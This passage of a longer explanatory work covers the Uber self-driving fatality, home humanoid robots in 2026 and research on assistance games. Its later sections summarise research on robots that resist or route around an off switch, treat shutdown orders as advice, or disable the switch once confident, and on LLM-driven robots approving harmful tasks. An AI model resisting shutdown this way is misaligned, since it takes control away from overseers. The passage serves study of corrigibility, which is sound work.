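Uber wanted to prevent violent manoeuvres in response to false alarms. This was reasonable, since a car that brakes hard for no visible reason may be hit from behind. Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle had rear-ended the test car. The NTSB doesn't say how many of these followed unexpected braking.

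Removing the one-second wait would not have been enough to save Herzberg. Uber limited how quickly the braking force could increase, so the brakes would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach full force, and only 1.2 seconds remained before impact. Braking for those 1.2 seconds would have slowed the car to roughly 35 mph, compared with the actual 39 mph. If the braking force could have increased four times as fast, as Uber later allowed, the car would have slowed to about 27 mph.

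The Volvo also had its own collision warning and emergency brake, but these switched off automatically whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk to find out what its own system would have done. The system began braking 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency. Although this was very late, the system braked hard at once, which slowed the car enough in 17 of the variations for her to get out of its way. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph.

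These results come from the manufacturer, and the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The car was also travelling slightly above 43 mph, the highest speed at which the system could avoid or soften a collision with a pedestrian. However, Thatcham Research, a British organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a standard Volvo and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The test car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

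### How the NTSB weighed the causes

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone, which was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. She looked down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, including five of the last six seconds. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records show she had not touched it for 19 minutes.

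The road was lit and nothing blocked the driver's view. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time to prevent the crash.

The NTSB found that Uber contributed to the crash by failing to assess risks adequately, supervise its operators effectively or address automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that rarely fails. The operator in the crash had completed the same route 73 times before. About five months earlier, Uber had stopped sending a second employee in each car. It had cameras facing the operators but rarely checked the recordings, even though it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules in less than a year. It had no safety division, and its head of operations also served as safety manager despite having no experience in safety management.

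Herzberg's own actions were also a factor. She crossed at night in front of an approaching car that she should have been able to see. The law required her to give way, and signs directed pedestrians to use the crosswalk. Her blood contained a high level of methamphetamine, which may have affected her perception or judgement. But the median had a brick feature that looked like a footpath leading to the road, which the city replaced with rocks after the crash. The last factor was the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of automated-vehicle testing.

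The NTSB included the wrong predictions in its findings but not in its statement of probable cause. It reasoned that experimental software is bound to fail sometimes, so a company testing it on public roads needs other safeguards to stop those failures from killing people. Uber relied on one person to notice errors that might occur once in thousands of trips, and research has repeatedly found that people are very bad at this kind of monitoring.

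### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed nine months later, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then the software could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk, and it kept an object's tracking history when it reclassified the object. Uber had also removed action suppression, allowed hard braking to make a collision less severe, and kept Volvo's emergency brake switched on after moving its own radars to another frequency. Each car again carried two employees, and a camera system sounded a chime if the one in the driver's seat looked away from the road for several seconds.

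At the NTSB's request, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through the revised software. The software classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, at a distance of 88 metres, and correctly predicted that she would cross the car's path. It would have started braking more than 4 seconds before the impact and prevented the crash.

This is encouraging but limited evidence. Uber ran the test itself, on the crash that had prompted many of the changes. The new version also contained other improvements, so the result doesn't show how much difference the new goal made. And because the new software recognised Herzberg correctly, the test gives little evidence of what it would do with a pedestrian it mistook for something else.

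Uber also reported that removing action suppression had not increased false alarms. But it had tested this only at speeds up to 25 mph. At those speeds, a car needs less than a third of the distance to stop that it needs at 45 mph, and the software has more time to check what it has detected.

### When the true goal is not on the list

Leaving out a goal is worse than considering it unlikely, because no evidence can then raise its probability. Suppose a forecaster gives a bicycle in a traffic lane a prior probability of 0.99 of following the lane and 0.01 of crossing it. Suppose also that the bicycle makes a certain sideways movement with probability 0.5 if it is crossing and 0.01 if it is following the lane. After one such movement, the probability of crossing rises to 0.34, and after two it rises to 0.96. If the forecaster doesn't include crossing as a possible goal, the probability of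 following the lane stays at 1 however far the bicycle moves sideways.

The NTSB doesn't publish the probabilities that Uber's software assigned to its predictions, so the crash doesn't show how confident the software was. But the car kept its speed for more than four seconds while a woman walked towards its lane, as it would have if the software had assigned zero probability to her entering the lane.

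Adding the missing goal works only until somebody does something else the designers didn't think of. A more general remedy is to widen the forecast when a person's behaviour fits none of the listed goals, as Fisac and colleagues' quadcopter did. When Uber's software could not identify an object, it instead made the narrowest forecast possible, that the object would not move. The software also reclassified Herzberg repeatedly, which was good evidence that its predictions were unreliable, and it could have slowed down for that reason alone. But a car that slows for every object it can't identify may slow very often.

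A robot arm can avoid relying on forecasts by stopping whenever somebody could reach it. This would be very difficult for a car in a city. At 44 mph, Uber's Volvo needed 2.1 seconds to stop with the brakes fully applied, and in that time a person walking at Herzberg's pace covers about 3.4 metres. To be able to stop for anyone who might step into its lane, a car would have to crawl past every occupied pavement, so it has to predict which people intend to cross instead.

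Braking can be unsafe when a prediction might be wrong, as a crash in San Francisco on 3 June 2022 showed. A driverless Cruise taxi was turning left across oncoming traffic. According to *Cruise recalls its robotaxis after passenger injured in crash* (McFarland, 2022), the taxi stopped in the junction because its software predicted that an oncoming car would turn in front of it. The car went straight on and hit the taxi. NBC San Diego reports that the car was doing about 40 mph, 15 above the limit, and had moved out of a right-turn lane, which helps explain the wrong prediction.

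*GM's Cruise unit recalls and revises self-driving software after crash* (Shepardson, 2022) reports that the crash injured two people and that Cruise updated the software in 80 vehicles. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), filed with US regulators, counts one such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns of this kind. The taxi's software had made a wrong prediction and braked to avoid what it judged would be a severe head-on collision, which left the taxi stopped in the other car's path. Uber's car, by contrast, had failed to brake because its software put Herzberg in the wrong lane.

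## Home humanoids in 2026: capabilities, safety tests and rules

NEO, a humanoid robot that could carry forks to the table, is now on sale, although hardly anyone outside 1X, the American company that makes it, seems to have one yet. It is 168 cm tall and weighs 30 kg. In *NEO Home Robot*, Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) announced a price of $20,000, or $499 a month for customers willing to wait longer, and promised the first deliveries for 2026.

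According to 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026), customers reserved 10,000 robots in five days, the whole of the first year's production. Smartmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* notes that a reservation required only a refundable $200 deposit. That is 1 per cent of the robot's price, so the reservations show interest more than commitment to buy.

1X began full production of NEO in California at the end of April 2026 and gave priority to employees, who test the robots at home. On 3 November, Koetsier (2026) still described NEO as "upcoming" in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*. Most evidence of what it can do therefore comes from the company's demonstrations and a few press tests.

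Other home humanoids are due later. In *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, Lambert (2026) reports that Elon Musk now expects customers to receive Tesla's robot in late 2027, with industrial customers coming before households. *Media Monitor* (2026) describes Voxel, a $20,000 robot that tidies rooms, with deliveries planned for 2028 or later.

### What NEO can do alone

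1X divides the housework between the robot and its own staff, who can control NEO remotely by wearing a virtual-reality headset.

| Who controls NEO | Tasks |
|---|---|
| NEO, from the first day | opening the door to guests, fetching things, switching off lights |
| NEO, in 1X's demonstrations | carrying a mug to the kitchen, watering a plant, ironing a shirt |
| A 1X employee, by appointment | jobs NEO hasn't learned, such as getting ready for a dinner party |
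| Nobody at first | cooking, which 1X blocks |

The boundary between the first three rows is unclear. OODA Loop's *1X NEO household robot set to launch by the end of 2026* notes that 1X has not said which functions will work without human help at launch. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* suggests that the robot probably can't handle tasks longer than about 30 seconds alone.

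Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* spent a day with NEO in October 2025. It put forks in the dishwasher, wiped a table, folded her sweater and got water from the fridge. A remote operator controlled all of this, according to Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026). Smartmania reports that in one early press test, NEO took over a minute to fetch water and two minutes to fold one garment, and nearly fell over while closing the dishwasher.

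The operator presumably knew what the journalist wanted, so even perfect goal inference would not make NEO much quicker at fetching water.

In January 2026, 1X introduced a model that generates a short video of how a task should look and then turns the video into movements. Smartmania reports that the model needs 12 seconds of computing for every five seconds of movement. If the robot stood still while it planned, a minute of movement would take nearly three and a half minutes, and each plan would be based on where people had been 12 seconds before the robot started moving.

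The hardware has since improved, but Vargas (2026) writes in *Home robots can already walk* that NEO's new touch-sensitive hands still need reliable autonomy before the robot can handle everyday chores. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, has said that NEO will do most tasks autonomously by the end of 2026, though not very well at first, according to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*. Musk, a competitor, is more sceptical about the whole field. He claims that no humanoid, including his own, can yet pick up a plate, wash it, dry it and put it away by itself, according to *Роботът на Tesla Optimus ще може да мие чинии до 18 месеца*.

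### Does NEO infer what people want?

Jang and colleagues describe chores that begin when the owner writes a list, sets a time, presses a button or speaks a command. They also promise that NEO will "provide help where needed", and 1X claims on its order page that NEO understands gestures and expressions. Neither source describes the robot watching someone lay a table and fetching the forks unasked, as NOPA does in simulation.

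The feature in the launch statement closest to goal inference recognises ingredients on the counter and suggests dishes. The robot has to guess what the owner might like to eat. The owner can ignore a bad suggestion, but if the robot started cooking on the same guess, it would use up the ingredients.

A robot that follows instructions still has to infer a lot. New Atlas reports that owners will be able to give general commands such as "organize the entryway". Suppose the woman has left a parcel by the front door so that she'll remember to post it. If the robot puts the parcel in a cupboard, it has misread her goal even though it obeyed her command. So a product that acts only on instructions can make the same kind of mistake as the household helpers in the simulations.

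Scheduling the tidying for when the owner is at work makes these mistakes harder to correct. The simulated person in Watch-And-Help could take the wine glass back out of the dishwasher, but an absent owner can't react, and she may not notice the parcel is gone until the post office has closed. It would be better for the robot to ask about objects it is unsure of when it receives the instruction, while she is still there to answer.

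When a job is unfamiliar to the robot, 1X has a remote employee infer what the owner wants. The employee probably understands "organize the entryway" better than the robot does, but has never met the owner and doesn't know why the parcel is there either.

### Accidents and their causes

In June 2026, a humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree kicked a child at a show. The robot was performing a routine, so the accident is evidence that a moving humanoid is physically dangerous, not that the robot misread what the child wanted. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* describes a weakness of such routines that Jim Fan of Nvidia calls the "blind gymnast" problem. A robot can rehearse a movement in simulation until it looks impressive, then fail to adapt when a kerb or a small child gets in the way.

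Other incidents had different causes. SlashGear describes a Tesla robot that collapsed on camera, apparently because its remote operator had disconnected. Компьютерра reports that NEO lost its balance in a test by the *New York Times* podcast *Hard Fork*. Better goal inference would not have prevented any of these incidents. The Unitree robot needed to detect the child and stop, and the Tesla robot needed to respond safely to losing its connection.

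None of these incidents involved a robot injuring someone at home because it misread a person's goal. That is weak evidence of safety, because few robots are used where they could cause such an injury. Hindustan Times cites an estimate by the research firm Counterpoint that more than 60 per cent of robots shipped in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment, data collection or research.

1X has tried to make collisions less harmful by keeping NEO light, padding its body and covering its joints so that they can't pinch fingers. NEO's hands can move at up to 8 metres per second, according to 1X's specifications. At that speed a hand covers 80 cm in a tenth of a second, so keeping people at a safe distance, as factories do, would be impractical in a kitchen. But padding doesn't help when the robot carries out the wrong action correctly, such as putting a metal bowl in the microwave. Blocking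 cooking prevents some of the worst of these mistakes, much as Fern and colleagues stopped their helper from pouring.

### Bad instructions and misunderstood people

Language models increasingly interpret commands for robots, so researchers have tested whether the models recognise dangerous commands. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Hundt, Azeem and colleagues (2025) asked several models whether various tasks were acceptable for a robot. Every model approved at least one task that could cause serious harm, and the models overwhelmingly approved taking a mobility aid, such as a wheelchair or cane, from its user.

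In that test, the command states what the robot should do, so the harm comes from obeying a bad instruction. The same blind spot could also cause harm through a misunderstanding. If a woman says "clear the hallway" and only wants the shoes moved, a robot might put her walking frame in a cupboard. The study did not test this. It also used written questions instead of moving robots, and it first circulated in 2024, so its models are well behind those of 2026. The finding is still relevant to 1X, which hopes eventually to help elderly and disabled people, though eWeek's *1X’s $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026* reports that the company is still refining these uses.

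*SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024) also tests whether simulated household agents obey hazardous instructions. It has 750 tasks, 450 of them hazardous. When the instructions were detailed, the most cautious agent refused only 10 per cent of the hazardous tasks. The agents understood the instructions and followed them.

*IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents handle dangers that arise while they carry out harmless instructions. Its 161 household scenarios contain 388 hazards, and the agent must deal with each one at the right moment, for example by turning off the stove after using it. An agent that leaves the stove on has understood what the person wants but overlooked a danger. Prompting the models to reason about safety made them safer but often stopped them from finishing the task.

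ASIMOV, a set of safety tests from Google DeepMind, draws partly on hospital records of injuries. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents its second version, which turns written accounts of injuries into images and videos of situations becoming dangerous. This version comes closer to testing whether a model understands people, because the model has to recognise that someone is about to get hurt. But it rarely has to work out what that person is trying to do, since a woman on a wobbly ladder doesn't want to fall, whatever her reason for climbing it.

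These tests measure little of the harm that misread goals can cause. A better test could change only the evidence about what the person wants, as Warneken and Tomasello's experiments with infants did. For example, a woman could tell a robot to "take that away" in two identical hallways. In the first, she has just sat down beside her walking frame. In the second, she has replaced a broken frame with a new one and is pointing at the broken one. The robot should take the frame away only in the second hallway, so a robot that always obeys or always refuses would fail the test.

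### Being watched at home

A helper that infers goals from behaviour often has to watch a person for a long time before it is useful. NOPA needed about ten steps to work out which table a person was laying. A helper that learns a person's routine needs days or weeks. NEO has the sensors for this, with two wide-angle cameras in its head and four microphones.

NEO's privacy controls mostly concern remote operators. According to Smartmania, an owner has to schedule a session and then admit the operator by voice or phone, and lights on the robot's head change colour while the operator is in control. 1X also promises to blur people in the operator's view and to let owners mark rooms the robot may not enter.

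These protections reduce what a robot can infer. Blurring a person may hide where she is looking, which is a clue to her goal, while leaving the letters on her table visible. A robot that stays out of the bathroom can't clean it or see that somebody has fallen there. Owners may reasonably accept these losses, but designers can't promise both the most privacy and the best-informed help.

1X's statements about data are not entirely consistent. The Jerusalem Post reports Børnich as saying that 1X would have to ask early customers to let operators see into their homes, because it can't improve the product without their data. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* quotes a later-stage promise in the company's FAQ that owners can opt out of sharing data, and that 1X neither sells the data nor uses it to build a profile of them. Smartmania adds that even if owners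 don't share data, NEO sometimes sends sensor data to 1X's servers to complete a task, though 1X says it doesn't store the data there.

A home robot that knows someone always has coffee at eight has a profile of her in the ordinary sense, even if that profile never leaves the robot. Its inferences can also reveal more than its camera images. One picture of two plates reveals little, but a record that she sets a second place every Thursday suggests a regular visitor.

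People who agree to let a home robot record them may still lose control over who sees the recordings. In 2020, development versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum cleaner photographed the homes of testers who had agreed to data collection. Contract workers in Venezuela who labelled objects in the pictures shared some of them, including one of a woman on the toilet, in closed social media groups. iRobot and the labelling company said that this broke their agreements.

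### What the rules require

ISO 13482, the international safety standard for personal-care robots, dates from 2014 and covers robots that do household tasks, assist a person's movements or carry people. It requires manufacturers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse and to ensure that an autonomous robot's wrong decisions don't create an unacceptable risk of harm. They can meet the second requirement by making decisions more reliable or by limiting the damage from wrong ones. This requirement fits misread goals well, although the standard doesn't specify how a robot should infer goals or how often it may be mistaken. The revision of the standard widens its scope to service robots in general.

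ISO is also preparing ISO 25785-1 for robots that have to balance actively. Cutting the power to an ordinary robot arm usually makes it safer, but a walking robot that loses power may fall on someone nearby. The standard is for industrial robots, so it would not cover a home humanoid, even one with the same legs. ISO has not finished the text, so its requirements on foreseeable human behaviour are not yet settled.

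The European Union's Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 applies from 20 January 2027, the year 1X plans to start selling outside the United States. Manufacturers must assess the risks of both intended use and misuse that could result from "readily predictable human behaviour". Obvious examples would be a child hanging from a robot's arm, or a person reaching past the robot for a plate while it unloads the dishwasher.

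The regulation adds requirements for machines whose behaviour develops through learning. Where relevant, they have to respond appropriately to people's words, gestures, facial expressions and movements, and tell people in an understandable way what they are going to do and why. They must also keep to their defined task and space. If a robot announced "I'm putting this parcel in the cupboard", an owner who was at home would have a chance to stop it.

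## Assistance games: robots that stay uncertain about what people want

Announcing an action in advance helps only if the robot then lets its owner stop it. A robot with a fixed objective, such as fetching coffee, has a reason to resist being stopped, because it can't fetch the coffee once it's switched off. Four researchers at Berkeley, including Stuart Russell, proposed that a robot should instead aim to achieve whatever the person wants, without assuming it already knows what that is.

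### One objective that only the person knows

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) described this as a two-player game, now usually called an assistance game. The table shows its formal elements alongside the supper example.

| Element | In the kitchen |
|---|---|
| States | where the plates, the forks, the woman and the robot are |
| Actions for each player | what the woman can do next, and what the robot can do |
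| Transition rule | how likely each next state is, given what both of them do |
| Reward parameters, θ | what the woman wants, which only she knows |
| Reward function | the points for each step, which depend on θ and go equally to both players |
| Starting probabilities | how likely each starting state and each θ is, which both players know |
| Discount factor | how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one |

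The robot has to maximise a reward that it can't see, so it benefits from watching the woman it is helping and asking her questions. If it learns that she wants coffee, it makes her some, but it doesn't start to want coffee itself.

The woman also takes the robot into account, unlike the person in Fern and colleagues' model. She may do better by teaching it than by doing her own work efficiently.

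Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. Suppose a woman values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. She makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. If she considers only her own turn, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that she prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. Her own work is worth 0.02 less, but the robot's is worth 4.1 more. Making one of each is the better choice whenever she values a paperclip at between about 0.45 and 0.55.

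A robot that assumes people always act efficiently will misread someone who is trying to teach it. But the theory of assistance games also makes an awkward assumption, that the person and the robot will follow the best pair of strategies as if they had agreed on it in advance. Nobody can program the person to do her part.

Finding that pair is also slow. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues made the calculation exponentially easier by using the fact that the person already knows θ (*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2018). Their method also does not assume that she is fully rational.

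### The off-switch argument

The same four researchers then asked when such a robot would let a person switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot with an action in mind can act immediately without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off.

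Suppose a robot's action is worth +10 to a person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits for her decision and she is fully informed, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6.

Waiting is better because her decision depends on whether the action is good for her. If lightning switched the robot off half the time, regardless of what the action was worth, waiting would be worth −1, and the robot would do better to switch itself off.

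People also make mistakes. If she makes the wrong decision one time in ten, she allows a good action with probability 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.1. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 20 = 4.6, still well above the alternatives. The table shows what happens as the robot becomes more certain that the action is good.

| Probability that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for a person who never errs | Wait for a person who errs one time in ten |
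|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −2 | 6 | 4.6 |
| 0.90 | 7 | 9 | 7.9 |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 8.45 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.89 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

A robot that is certain gains nothing by waiting for a person's judgement, and it loses if she might be wrong. If she errs one time in ten, then with these payoffs the robot should wait for her only while the probability is between about 0.18 and 0.95. Above that range it should act without her, and below it the robot should switch itself off. Waiting is worthwhile at 0.6 even if she is wrong four times in ten, but at 0.99 only if she is wrong less than 2 per cent of the time.

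Sometimes a robot is clearly right to ignore a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. In their calculations, they assume that people err mostly when little is at stake and that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls these assumptions typically unrealistic. It works out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that five statistics are enough to determine that choice.

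Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that extra uncertainty does more harm when the robot has more actions to choose from. A designer therefore can't make a robot safe simply by keeping it unsure. If the evidence supports a probability of 0.99 but the designer has fixed the robot's belief at 0.6, the robot will keep waiting for approval. With a person who errs one time in ten, this loses about 0.8 points each time.

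### When the robot's model is wrong

The robot in the last row of the table may be certain because it has learned a lot about the person, or because its designer left out the possibility that the action could harm her. In the second case, the robot has no reason to wait from the first day, and no evidence will change that. Similarly, no evidence could have led Uber's software to infer the crossing goal it lacked.

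Carey (2017) describes a similar failure in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on a preference that only the person knows. In one robot in ten, a programmer has reversed a sign, so the robot values the −50 outcome at +54. That robot takes the risky action whatever the person tells it, because its formula gives the action a value of at least 2 under either preference. The −50 outcome therefore happens in 5 per cent of cases and contributes −2.5 to the average. The other cases can contribute at most 1.9, so the average is negative and nobody should switch on a robot with this chance of error.

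Telling the faulty robot to shut down doesn't help, because it treats the order as advice and its formula still favours carrying on. If engineers hard-code it to obey, the average rises to 0.9, but the robot will take a route on which the button doesn't work if that route leads to the same outcome. If the reward for shutting down is large, even a sound robot shuts down instead of working. Giving it exactly the reward it would have received by continuing works only if avoiding the button carries a small penalty.

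Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorem assumes that the robot's model is correct, so a natural response is for designers to include more possibilities in it. That would help in many ordinary cases. The robot could also check its model against what people do. In one proposal, it follows orders for a while and makes its own decisions only if its model predicted those orders well. Carey points out that a robot that can't tell two actions apart would pass this test and then keep choosing the worse one.

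No computer can reason about every possible world and every possible set of values. An off switch is for when something else has failed, so it shouldn't depend on everything else being right. Carey suggests a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, in a robot that has no incentive to remove it. SARA shield already does something similar on robot arms, stopping the arm without relying on the forecast used to plan its movement. Carey considers such a design feasible for assistance games but doesn't provide one.

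### What behaviour can't show

The robot also needs to know how a person's wishes lead to her actions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that behaviour alone can't establish this. They model a person as a reward function, which describes what she wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is some planner that would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

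Suppose a woman lays the table for two every evening. She may want two places laid and be good at getting what she wants. She may want the opposite and always choose the worst possible action for getting it. Or she may want nothing in particular and lay the table purely out of habit. All three explanations predict the same behaviour, so a robot couldn't work out which is true by watching her for another year. If the second were true, her pressing the robot's off switch would be a reason for it to carry on, because she always acts against what she wants.

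Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out the silly ones either. A planner that always does the opposite of what she wants takes hardly any more code to describe than the sensible one, and the "pure habit" explanation takes less, because it includes no description of her wants.

Their remedy is to build in assumptions about people that observation can't supply. Every helper in the household experiments already does this. Under the Boltzmann model, for example, people are more likely to choose good actions than bad ones, which is enough to reject the perverse table-layer. The result therefore doesn't rule out goal inference. It matters little for laying a table, but more when people make consistent mistakes. If someone who is trying to eat less opens the biscuit tin every evening, a robot that treats mistakes as random will conclude that she wants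 biscuits and start leaving the tin on the counter.

A person may also not yet know what she likes. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studies people who are still learning this by trying different options. A simulated helper that modelled this learning improved their results, but one that assumed they already knew their preferences could leave them worse off than no help.

Even a perfectly rational person's actions can leave the robot unsure of her goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* shows that the robot's confidence is limited when every action that is best for the true goal is also best for another goal. Suppose one action is best if she is laying the kitchen table, while that action and one other are equally good if she is laying the coffee table. With equal priors, seeing the shared action raises the probability of the kitchen table to at most two thirds, however large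 β is. To tell the robot more, she would have to choose her actions partly to inform it, and the robot would have to expect her to do so.

### When the uncertainty runs out

The more the robot learns about a person, the less it gains by waiting for her. Once it has learned all it can from her, it acts on its own estimate of what she wants. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) cites this objection as the "problem of fully updated deference", its name on the website Arbital.

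Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model makes the person the robot's only source of information about the objective. A robot with other sources might disable its off switch while still uncertain about the objective, learn what it needs from them, and then decide for itself.

This is harmless if the robot's estimate is right. At a probability of 0.99, acting is worth 9.7, while the person who errs one time in ten would get only 8.89 by deciding for herself, so she is better off with a robot that no longer listens to her. But that depends entirely on the 0.99 being correct, which brings back Carey's objection. A robot with a wrong model also becomes confident, and an observer can't tell it from a robot with a correct model until something goes wrong.

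The standard game also keeps θ fixed, so the robot's uncertainty can only shrink over time. Real goals change, as in Ma and colleagues' example of a cake for 12 guests, one of whom couldn't eat dairy. A robot that allowed for such changes would never be completely sure what the person wanted for supper tonight, so it would keep some reason to listen. The designer would still have to get that allowance for change right.

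### Learning while helping

A designer who accepts these risks could still have the robot learn a reward function first and act on it afterwards. The helper in Watch-And-Help worked this way, so it could not learn from the person's corrections. Shah, Freire and colleagues argued in 2020 that assistance has advantages over this approach. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* draws on their argument that a helper that learns while it assists can reduce the uncertainty that matters for its own decisions.

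Suppose the robot doesn't know five things about how the woman likes her supper, and each question counts as a loss of 4 steps, as before. A robot that asks all five questions first loses 20 steps. If only one answer would change what the robot does tonight, a robot that learns as it goes loses 4. It can also fetch the plates before it asks, and ask about candles only if it finds some.

One advantage of separate learning is that somebody can inspect the learned reward function before the robot acts on it. But a reward function for an entire household would be hard to check, and the person would probably discover most of its mistakes by watching the robot work.

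### A building assistant with 10^400 possible goals

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only when they were tiny, with perhaps ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trained a helper for a game with more than 10^400 possible goals. A person builds a house in a version of Minecraft, a block-building computer game, and the helper works alongside her without seeing the plan. The site measures 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and each position can hold one of nine materials or air. Both players gain a point for every block either of them correctly places or removes, and lose a point for every mistake.

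Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method. Early in training, most blocks the helper placed were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped a little, but they warn that this could be dangerous because such a helper may gain by preventing the person from building so that it can do the work itself.

Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from choosing actions. A neural network estimates which material belongs at each position, which is far easier than assigning a probability to each of 10^400 possible houses. It also predicts what the person will do next. Monte Carlo tree search uses both predictions to choose the helper's actions. The method extends AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, games whose rules and aim are known.

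The table shows the results with a simulated person on houses that did not appear in training.

| Helper | Blocks the person placed or removed | House completed (per cent) | Share of the house built by the helper (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 71 | none |
| Best version of PPO | 191 | 74 | 7 |
| AssistanceZero | 158 | 80 | 27 |

The helpers' performance depended heavily on the simulated person they trained with. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of how people build. The two that simply maximised reward finished houses much faster than real people and predicted real people's actions badly, and helpers trained with them did worst. The best helpers came from models that combined planning with imitation of 18 recorded building sessions by five people. This gives practical support to Armstrong and Mindermann's point, because the helper needed a better account of how people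 plan, and that account came from outside the reward function.

In the human study, 16 people each built one house five times: once for practice, then alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human helper, and with a helper trained to imitate the expert. They didn't know which helper they had. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the human expert's at 4.0 and the imitator's at 1.7. They placed and removed significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed that it learned from corrections. When it had built a wall too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

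The imitator was a weak competitor because it had only a handful of recorded sessions of expert help to learn from, so the comparison with building alone is more informative. The study also provides little evidence about the off-switch argument. A wrong block loses one point and takes a moment to remove, so the helper never faced a decision where waiting for approval would have mattered much. The helper also learned to respond to a fixed model of a person, which built its house without trying to teach the helper anything.

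### Helping without inferring a goal

A robot that often infers goals wrongly might do better not to infer them. In *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020), the robot instead tries to increase the person's empowerment, which measures how much her actions can affect what happens. When each action has only one possible outcome, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states she can reach within a given time. If boxes block a hallway and she can reach only 4 places, her empowerment is 2 bits (log₂ 4). If the robot moves a box and she can reach 16, it rises to 4 bits. The robot doesn't need to know where she is going. Opening a door too small for her, or a second door into the same room, wouldn't raise her empowerment, because neither would let her reach anywhere new.

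They compared this with goal inference in a grid where a simulated person was surrounded by heavy blocks that only the helper could move. The table shows how often she reached her goal and, in brackets, the average number of steps she took when she succeeded.

| Helper | Trapped in a corner | Trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Considers two goals, including the true one | 100% (4.4) | 100% (2.6) |
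| Considers two goals, both wrong | 92% (4.5) | 55% (3.3) |
| Considers every square | 90% (4.4) | 50% (2.3) |
| Increases empowerment | 100% (5.2) | 100% (4.8) |
| Knows the goal | 100% (4.1) | 100% (1.9) |

Goal inference worked best when the helper had a short, correct list of possible goals. When the list was long or wrong, the helper sometimes pushed a block onto the square the person wanted. The person then waited beside it, which gave the helper no further evidence, and both stayed there until time ran out. A real person would probably have pointed at the block or complained, so the problem is smaller than the 50 per cent figure suggests. Du and colleagues suggest combining goal inference with empowerment, since a helper that switched to empowerment at that point would have moved the block away.

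They also tested a simplified measure of empowerment with people landing a simulated spacecraft. The helper learned to steady the craft, and its users landed successfully more often. Both tasks suit the method because moving freely is useful for reaching almost any destination, but a helper based on empowerment did poorly in NOPA's household tests. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) extends the approach by calculating empowerment over many steps, whereas earlier assistants looked only one step ahead.

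### The other people in the room

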